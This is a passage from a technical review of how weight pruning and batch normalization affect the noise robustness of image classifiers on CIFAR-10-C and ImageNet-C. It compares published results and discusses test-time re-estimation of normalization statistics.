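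The networks were trained with ordinary augmentation and no corrupted images. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the mean over the nine other corruptions that Hooker and colleagues list.

| Weights removed | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Noise accuracy | Drop | Nine other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 32.9 | 52.9 |
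| 70% | 75.0 | 42.0 | 39.9 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 50.8 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 25.3 | 29.7 | 42.9 | 47.8 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 14.2 points on noise, 5.1 on the nine other corruptions and 4.1 on clean images. This is strong evidence that gradual pruning harms noise robustness in particular, because the result comes from many trained copies of each network. The largest relative loss was 40%, on impulse noise. Hooker and colleagues attribute that figure to shot noise in their main text, but it matches the impulse noise accuracies in their appendix. The unpruned network's noise accuracy is far above Dapello and colleagues' 27%, probably because Hooker and colleagues did not use the stored JPEG files.

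Pruning might hurt robustness to noise most because a filter with fewer weights can average out less noise. If a filter has m non-zero weights that add up to 1, its noise gain is at least 1/m, and it reaches that minimum only when all the weights are equal. The minimum for a 3×3 filter is therefore 1/9 with all nine weights and 1/3 with only three. A network that has lost 90% of its weights keeps, on average, fewer than one weight per 3×3 kernel. It can still average across channels and over several layers, so the bound doesn't prove that pruned networks must be fragile.

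Hooker and colleagues also pruned a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Removing 90% of the weights lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, but they did not test the pruned networks on corrupted images.

### Pruning in repeated rounds

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, did test on CIFAR-10-C. They pruned networks after training instead of during it:

1. Train the network to completion.
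2. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, choosing those closest to zero across the whole network.
3. Retrain what is left for as many epochs as before, with the same learning rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is small enough.

The researchers also tried a variant that accounts for typical activations, and two methods that delete whole filters. They trained each architecture with its original recipe, without corrupted images, and repeated every experiment three times.

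Their score, the prune potential, is the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping the error within 0.5 points of the unpruned network's error on the same test images. They calculated it separately for each corruption, at severity 3 only. The table gives the results, in percent, for deleting the smallest weights.

| Network | Clean images | Mean over corruptions | Worst corruption |
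|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0 |
| ResNet-56 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-110 | 96.3 | 77.9 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0 |
| DenseNet-22 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 24.9 |
| Wide ResNet-16-8 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |

Pruning could remove 85% of ResNet-20's weights without reducing its accuracy on clean images, but almost any pruning made it worse on images with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise.

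A network that lost 0.6 points at every level of pruning would have a potential of zero, and so would one that lost 20. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned single weights from ResNet-20, the average error over all corruptions rose by up to about two points more than the error on clean images. When they pruned filters, it rose by up to about three points more. The margin of 0.5 points is also small compared with the several points by which noise accuracy can differ between training runs.

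Liebenwein and colleagues could remove 90% of a Wide ResNet-16-8's weights with little harm, even on its worst corruption. They suggest that wide layers absorb noise by spreading it out and that shallow networks amplify it less. A Wide ResNet's stem is no wider than usual, so spare capacity in the later layers is a likelier explanation than averaging out the noise.

They also repeated the experiment with some corruptions, including impulse and shot noise, added to both training and retraining. On the corruptions held out of training, which included Gaussian noise, ResNet-20's mean potential rose from 66.7% to 84.7% and its lowest from zero to 72.6%, though the two sets of test corruptions were not identical. Because this is noise augmentation, the result is not evidence about clean training, but it shows that a small, sparse network has enough capacity to handle noise when some noise is included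 in training.

### Pruned networks that beat their originals

By contrast, *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10 at five levels, from 50% to 95% of the weights removed, and found that four could match or beat the dense (unpruned) network on CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | How it prunes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train for 160 epochs, delete all the unwanted weights at once, train for 40 more epochs at a low learning rate |
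| Gradual magnitude pruning | Delete the smallest weights step by step during a single training run |
| Weight rewinding | Train, delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, train again, repeat |
| Learning-rate rewinding | The same, but keep the trained values and restart only the learning-rate schedule |
| Edge-popup | Never train the weights; learn which random weights to keep |
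| Biprop | Like edge-popup, but also reduce the weights to two values |

Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning made networks less robust, especially at high levels of pruning. The other methods did better. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained without AugMix or noise, averaged over three runs. The mean covers all 15 corruptions at five severities. For edge-popup and biprop, the table uses the versions that remove the same share of weights from every layer.

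| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, 95% removed | Mean, 80% removed | Mean, 90% removed | Mean, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1 (none removed) | 73.7 (none removed) | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Edge-popup | 94.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| Biprop | 93.8 | 76.1 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Learning-rate rewinding gained about two points at every level and also raised clean accuracy. Weight rewinding gained 0.6 points, a difference that a change of random seed can produce. Edge-popup and biprop gained the most at 80%, but little or none of that gain remained at 95%.

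Noise accounts for little of the gain from learning-rate rewinding. The dense network scored 46.5% under Gaussian noise, 59.1% under shot noise and 54.0% under impulse noise, an average of 53.2%. With learning-rate rewinding, accuracy under Gaussian noise was about 48% at all three pruning levels. Some of the networks made by pruning random weights reached about 60%, despite their lower clean accuracy. Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same contrast in Fourier heat maps of Conv8, a plain convolutional network, with 80% of the weights removed. Edge-popup and biprop lowered its error at nearly all frequencies, whereas the rewinding methods gave mild to moderate improvements and the two traditional methods raised the error at many frequencies.

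These gains are small compared with those from augmenting the training data. The dense ResNet-18's noise accuracy rose from 53.2% to 90.5% with noise augmentation and to 84.8% with AugMix.

### Why the studies disagree

Hooker et al. and Diffenderfer et al. both found that gradual magnitude pruning reduces robustness. The gains that Diffenderfer et al. reported on CIFAR-10-C came from methods that Hooker et al. did not try, so the two results do not really contradict each other.

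Liebenwein and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with *A Winning Hand*, because their procedure is essentially learning-rate rewinding. It keeps the trained weights, restarts the learning-rate schedule and prunes in many rounds. The choice of method therefore can't explain why one group reports losses and the other reports gains.

Size explains part of the difference. A ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights, so removing 85% leaves about 40,000. A ResNet-18 has 11.2 million, so removing 95% leaves about 560,000. Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that pruning helps only if the original network has far more weights than it needs. The result for the Wide ResNet-16-8, which is about as large as a ResNet-18, supports this claim, but VGG16 is larger than either and still had a prune potential of zero on its worst corruption.

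The scores also differ. Diffenderfer and colleagues average over 15 corruptions, which can obscure a loss on one type, while the prune potential for a single corruption shows that loss. A network whose accuracy under Gaussian noise hardly changes, like the ResNet-18 with learning-rate rewinding, can look better than its original on the mean but borderline on prune potential.

The gains may also come from longer training. In *A Winning Hand*, the dense ResNet-18 trained for 160 epochs. Each round of rewinding adds 148 epochs, and reaching 95% takes 13 rounds, for a total of 2,084. Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to find out which part of the procedure matters by starting from fine-tuning at 95% and changing one thing at a time:

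| Procedure at 95% removed | Mean accuracy over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|
| One round of pruning, longer retraining | 70.9 |
| The same, with the learning rate restarted | 72.6 |
| Four or more rounds | At least 75 |
| Dense network, for comparison | 73.7 |

Diffenderfer and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds of pruning are critical. But four rounds also mean 752 epochs of training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pruning gradually from that of training for longer. Putting a dense ResNet-18 through the same cycles without pruning it would separate them. The comparison also mixes architectures, since the rewound networks were ordinary ResNet-18s and the dense one was a Preact-ResNet-18. They chose the Preact version because it was more accurate and more robust, so the mismatch probably put the pruned networks at a disadvantage.

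### Sparse networks since 2025

Recent work on sparse networks has focused on how to train them. *SAFE* (2025) prunes while steering training toward flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On CIFAR-10-C, its sparse networks were more accurate on average than those from ADMM, an established method that alternates between fitting the data and enforcing sparsity. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to heavily pruned ResNet-18s. It uses the same 220-epoch schedule for every pruning method, which removes the difference in training length that complicates *A Winning Hand*.

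Both papers report averages over 19 corruptions, only four of which are noise. They also study the training method, and flat minima could help a dense network as well. The 14-point loss in Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 is still the clearest measurement of how much pruning can reduce noise robustness under clean training, but it applies to one pruning method on ImageNet.

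## Batch normalization when noise shifts its statistics

Most of the convolutional networks compared so far, pruned or not, contain batch normalization, whose stored averages fit clean images better than noisy ones. Replacing those averages after training can recover much of the accuracy lost to noise without changing any weights, so it is debatable whether the architecture causes the loss.

### Stored means and variances

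During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel over all positions in all images of the batch. It then transforms every value h in that channel:

h′ = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Training adjusts the scale γ and the shift β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, running averages kept during training replace μ and σ², so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

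Suppose a filter's output has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and independent noise adds a variance of 1. The total variance is now 2, but the batch normalization layer still divides by the stored standard deviation of 1. Its output has a standard deviation of 1.41, larger than the 1 that later layers were trained on. The mean is still correct, but the extra spread raises the average activation after the ReLU from 0.40 to 0.56 if the values are normally distributed. The next batch normalization layer then subtracts a stored mean that is too small.

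Re-estimating the statistics means computing μ and σ² from noisy images instead of clean ones. If noise doubles a channel's variance from 1 to 2, the layer then divides by 1.41, which restores the standard deviation to 1 but shrinks the signal to 0.71 of its original scale. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so re-estimation removes none of it from the channel. Re-estimation helps by returning the values to the range that later layers expect and by changing the relative scales of the channels.

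### Why filters for fine detail suffer most

Clean photographs contain little fine detail, so the output of a filter tuned to fine detail varies little on them. Batch normalization divides that output by its small standard deviation, which amplifies the channel and any noise in it.

A filter that averages nine pixels multiplies the noise variance by 1/9, while one that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour multiplies it by 2. The clean variances below are assumed, but plausible for photographs. The noise is the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.10).

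| | Averaging filter | Difference filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on clean images | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| Variance added by noise | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Standard deviation after dividing by the stored value | 1.01 | 2.08 |
| Scale of the signal after re-estimation | 0.99 | 0.48 |

If the next layer adds the two channels, and a pattern raises each by 1 on clean images, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sum is 1.1 with stored statistics and 1.7 with re-estimated ones. Re-estimation raises the ratio by giving the noisier channel less weight. This gain would disappear if noise affected all channels equally.

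Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues proved a related weakness in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (November 2026). A network's worst-case sensitivity to its input can grow exponentially with the number of normalization layers, even if no weight matrix enlarges its input. The proof uses two nearly identical inputs, one composed of only a few basic patterns and the other with a tiny component outside them. Repeated normalization enlarges that component. Clean images are close to the first kind of input, and pixel noise adds components in every direction.

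Experiments by Soleymani and colleagues on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with this account. Noise confined to an image's own patterns did much less damage than noise of the same level that added new patterns. But the theorem covers specially chosen weights and layers that compute their statistics from the current input. The usual test uses stored statistics, which make each layer a fixed rescaling, so the proof does not directly cover it.

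### Networks with and without batch normalization

The most direct evidence that batch normalization harms noise robustness comes from Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They trained three CIFAR-10 architectures with and without batch normalization, using crops and flips but no noise. Two were plain stacks of convolutions, VGG8 and VGG13, and the third was a Wide ResNet-28-10. The Wide ResNet needs Fixup, a scheme that starts training from carefully scaled weights, to train without normalization, and its Fixup version kept one batch normalization layer just before the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent over the five severities, averaged over three seeds for the VGGs and five for the Wide ResNet.

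| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Noise accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, without | 87.9 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 22.8 |
| VGG8, with | 88.7 | 56.4 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 31.0 |
| VGG13, without | 91.7 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 25.5 |
| VGG13, with | 93.0 | 43.6 | 56.8 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| Wide ResNet, Fixup | 94.6 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 27.4 |
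| Wide ResNet, with | 95.9 | 51.2 | 63.0 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 39.2 |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy by about one point and lowered noise accuracy by 7 to 16 points. The normalized networks did worse on every noise type at every severity. The VGG8 pair is the best-controlled comparison, because both networks were trained with the same learning rate. The normalized VGG13 started with a learning rate ten times that of the unnormalized one, so part of its 16-point deficit may come from that difference.

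In a small experiment on MNIST, Galloway and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalization on one of those layers. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.9% with batch normalization and 98.0% without it, but accuracy under strong Gaussian noise was 76.6% with it and 93.0% without it.

The harm was mostly specific to noise. Over all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, batch normalization raised the mean error by only 1.6 to 2.0 points, and it improved the Wide ResNet's accuracy by 4.9 points on images with changed contrast. The harm also did not extend to ImageNet. Galloway and colleagues tested four pretrained VGG networks, each with and without batch normalization, on images with added Gaussian noise. Batch normalization raised top-five accuracy by four to five points for VGG16 and VGG19, and changed it by no more than a point for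 VGG11 and VGG13.

### Re-estimating the statistics on noisy images

Benz and colleagues took networks trained on clean images and replaced the stored means and variances with those of 32 randomly chosen images that had the corruption under test. They used no labels. Across eight CIFAR-10 architectures, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by 5 to 11 points. For a ResNet-20 they also reported each noise type at severity 3, next to a network trained on that noise:

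| Noise | Stored statistics | Re-estimated | Trained on this noise | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 53% |
| Shot | 46.3 | 63.7 | 88.4 | 41% |
| Impulse | 59.2 | 66.4 | 91.5 | 22% |

Re-estimation almost doubled accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the network was still about 25 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the noise. The gain was smallest for impulse noise, probably because that noise alters only some values. At severity 3 it replaces 3% of them, so about 44% of the outputs of a 3×3 filter that reads three colours are computed entirely from unaltered values. Re-estimation shrinks these clean outputs along with the corrupted ones.

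A larger test from August 2026 found bigger gains. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, re-estimated the statistics of a clean-trained Wide ResNet-28-10 from batches of 200 images, for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.9 points on noise, 14.4 on blur, 7.3 on digital corruptions and 4.6 on weather. They also tested TENT, which re-estimates the statistics and then adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to make the network's predictions more confident. TENT gained 28.0 points on noise, so re-estimating the statistics accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

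On ImageNet-C, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, raised the noise accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 26.7% to 41.6% by re-estimating its batch normalization statistics. This gain is about twice that from smoothing filters in the downsampling layers, but the resulting accuracy is still far below that of noise augmentation. The mismatch also causes errors in the other direction, as the same network misclassified about 94% of clean images when its statistics were estimated from noisy ones.

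Schneider and colleagues also compared how different corruptions shift the statistics, and found that the noise types cause similar shifts. They suggest this may be why training on Gaussian noise helps against other noise, since the network's stored statistics then already fit several kinds of noisy images.

The benefit of re-estimating statistics depends on which statistics and which layers are re-estimated. When Benz and colleagues re-estimated only the variances, the ResNet-20's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 79.3%, compared with 73.0% for means and variances together and 68.2% for stored statistics. Means estimated from 32 images may be too unreliable to help such a small network. On ImageNet-C, however, re-estimating either one alone gave lower accuracy than re-estimating neither. In a ResNet-18, re-estimating only the first third of the layers gave 83.1%, almost as much as re-estimating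 all of them (84.3%), while re-estimating only the last third gave 73.5%, no better than the original network. This fits the noise account, since the fine-detail filters in the first layers receive the noise directly.

### How many noisy images it takes

A variance computed from very few images is unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored one:

σ² = N/(N + n) · σ²(stored) + n/(N + n) · σ²(new)

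Here n is the number of test images, and N is a number chosen in advance that sets the weight of the stored value. The means follow the same rule. In the worked example, a stored variance of 1 and a new variance of 2 combine to 1.5 when N = 16 and n = 16. The table shows the AlexNet-normalized mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which is 76.7% with stored statistics alone.

| Test images n | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
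|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

A suitable blend of the stored statistics and those computed from test images helps even with one image, and using more than 32 adds little. Without the stored statistics, it takes about eight images to do better than the original network.

The number of images needed is similar on CIFAR-10-C. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 improved clearly under Gaussian noise with two images, with no significant further improvement beyond 32. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) found that models performed well with 100.

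Adapting on very small batches can increase error. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results for EATA, a more selective relative of TENT that Guha Majumdar and Saha found to score within 0.1 points of plain re-estimation on average. EATA raised a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 45.5% with batches of two images, but lowered it to 34.2% with batches of four and 21.0% with batches of 16. It raised the error of a more robust ResNeXt from 18.0% to 57.1% with batches of two and to 33.3% with batches of four.

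### When re-estimation fails

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, worked out what the method assumes. It can exactly undo a corruption that multiplies all of a channel's activations by one number and adds another, provided both numbers are the same for every image and every position. Noise of uniform strength comes fairly close to this. Other changes to the test images do not:

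- **Few classes.** The statistics also depend on which objects are in the batch. When Burns and Steinhardt re-estimated them from CIFAR-10-C images of a single class, accuracy fell below 50%. Keeping the stored values in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers prevented most of the loss.
- **Changes in one part of the image.** After they blacked out the border of every CIFAR-10 image, the original network scored 65.0% and the re-estimated one 52.5%.
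- **Mixed corruptions.** When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still found a benefit on CIFAR-10-C with up to 19 corruptions mixed.

The method can also lower accuracy on clean or nearly clean images. Burns and Steinhardt's Wide ResNet-40-2 gained 11.3 points on CIFAR-10-C but lost two points on clean images, from 94.8% to 92.8%. They traced the loss to random crops during training, which put black padding at the edges of the images, so the stored statistics include padding that the test images lack. Cropping the test images the same way while computing the statistics, but not while classifying, removed the loss on clean images and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.6% to 86.7%. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that adaptation lowered accuracy in six or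 seven of the 75 conditions, all mild changes to brightness, fog, contrast or focus.

### Architecture or test-time adaptation?

Re-estimation needs no labels or retraining, but unlike the ordinary test, it uses information from a whole batch of test images. A batch from one CIFAR-10-C file contains 32 or 200 images with the same noise at the same strength. Re-estimation is therefore a form of test-time adaptation, one of the four routes to robustness, and its scores are not comparable with those of networks that process one image at a time.

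The single-image version is a borderline case. With n = 1 and N = 16, the prediction depends only on the image and on numbers fixed in advance, as it does for any architecture. With these settings, the ResNet-50 had an mCE of 71.4%, slightly better than the 72.4% and 72.0% that Schneider and colleagues measured for ResNet-50s trained with group normalization and with Fixup, respectively. However, they tuned N on the four extra corruptions, which include speckle noise.

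Nado and colleagues also tried computing the statistics from the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and severity and reusing them for all later batches, which reduced performance only marginally. Predictions then no longer depend on the rest of the batch, but the statistics still come from images with the same corruption as the test images.

Galloway and colleagues blame batch normalization for the loss of robustness. Schneider and colleagues disagree, because a network with re-estimated statistics beats networks without the layer. Both can be right. With stored statistics, the layer clearly lowers noise accuracy on CIFAR-10. The recovery after re-estimation shows that the learned filters still extract useful information from noisy images, and that the network misclassifies them because the scales are wrong.

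The choice of statistics also affects comparisons between other architectures. With stored statistics, the Wide ResNet-28-10 of Benz and colleagues was more accurate than their DenseNet on CIFAR-10-C, 78.4% to 76.7%. With re-estimated statistics, the DenseNet was more accurate, 87.6% to 86.8%. Some of the differences between architectures under noise may therefore reflect how far their statistics drift rather than how well their filters separate signal from noise. Testing each network with both kinds of statistics would show how much of the difference comes from drift.

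### Replacements that store no statistics

Other normalization layers compute their statistics from each image separately, in training and at test time. Instance normalization computes them for each channel, layer normalization for all channels together, and group normalization for groups of channels. All three adjust to noise automatically, but layer and group normalization divide several channels by the same number, so they correct each channel less precisely. If the averaging and difference filters from the earlier example each had variance 1 on clean images and formed one group, noise would raise the group's standard deviation to about 1.64. After normalization, the standard deviation of the difference filter's output would still be too large, at 1.27, and the averaging filter's would shrink to 0.62.

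Benz and colleagues trained ResNets with these layers on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Batch norm, stored | Batch norm, re-estimated | Group norm | Instance norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 83.2 |

Replacing batch normalization with group or instance normalization gained 7 to 9 points without needing a batch of noisy images. These gains are averages over all corruptions, so the gain on noise alone is unknown. On ImageNet-C the advantage was smaller or absent. A ResNet-50 scored 40.2% with batch normalization, 43.6% with group normalization and 34.4% with instance normalization.

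Removing normalization may be better still. *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022) compares batch, layer and instance normalization with no normalization in three CIFAR-10 architectures, trained without data augmentation. The networks without normalization performed best on CIFAR-10-C, although the normalized ones did well on clean images.

A third option is to keep batch normalization but estimate its statistics differently. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) applies a classical statistical correction that pulls unreliable estimates of the mean and variance toward a common value. A ResNet-9 with this correction was substantially more accurate on CIFAR-10 test images with added noise than one with the standard layer. Correcting only the means worked less well than correcting both, which agrees with evidence from Benz and colleagues that the variances matter most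 on CIFAR-10.

### What replacing the layer costs

Networks without batch normalization usually have lower clean accuracy, by about one point in the experiments of Galloway and colleagues. *Understanding and Improving Group Normalization* (2022) reports that batch normalization gave a ResNet-50 the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. *IBNorm* (2025) omits layer normalization from its CIFAR-10 comparison because batch normalization does so much better in convolutional networks. The difference can be tiny on ImageNet, where Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean error of 24.2% with Fixup and 23.9% with batch normalization.

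Removing batch normalization also makes training more fragile. Without it, VGG13 was the deepest VGG that Galloway and colleagues could train on CIFAR-10 with a standard initialization, and one of ten attempts failed. Newer designs may avoid both problems. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 without normalization layers that reached 83.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 82.2% for the version with batch normalization. The network without normalization also trained with one image per batch, while the normalized version stayed at chance accuracy.

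Replacing batch normalization also rules out the easiest form of adaptation. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) tests several adaptation methods on six networks, four of which use layer normalization. The standard versions of TENT and EATA left those four unchanged because there were no batch normalization layers to adjust. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, re-estimating the batch statistics reduces error more than switching to group normalization does. Schneider and colleagues measured an mCE of 76.7% with stored batch statistics, 72.4% with group normalization and 62.2% with re-estimated batch statistics.
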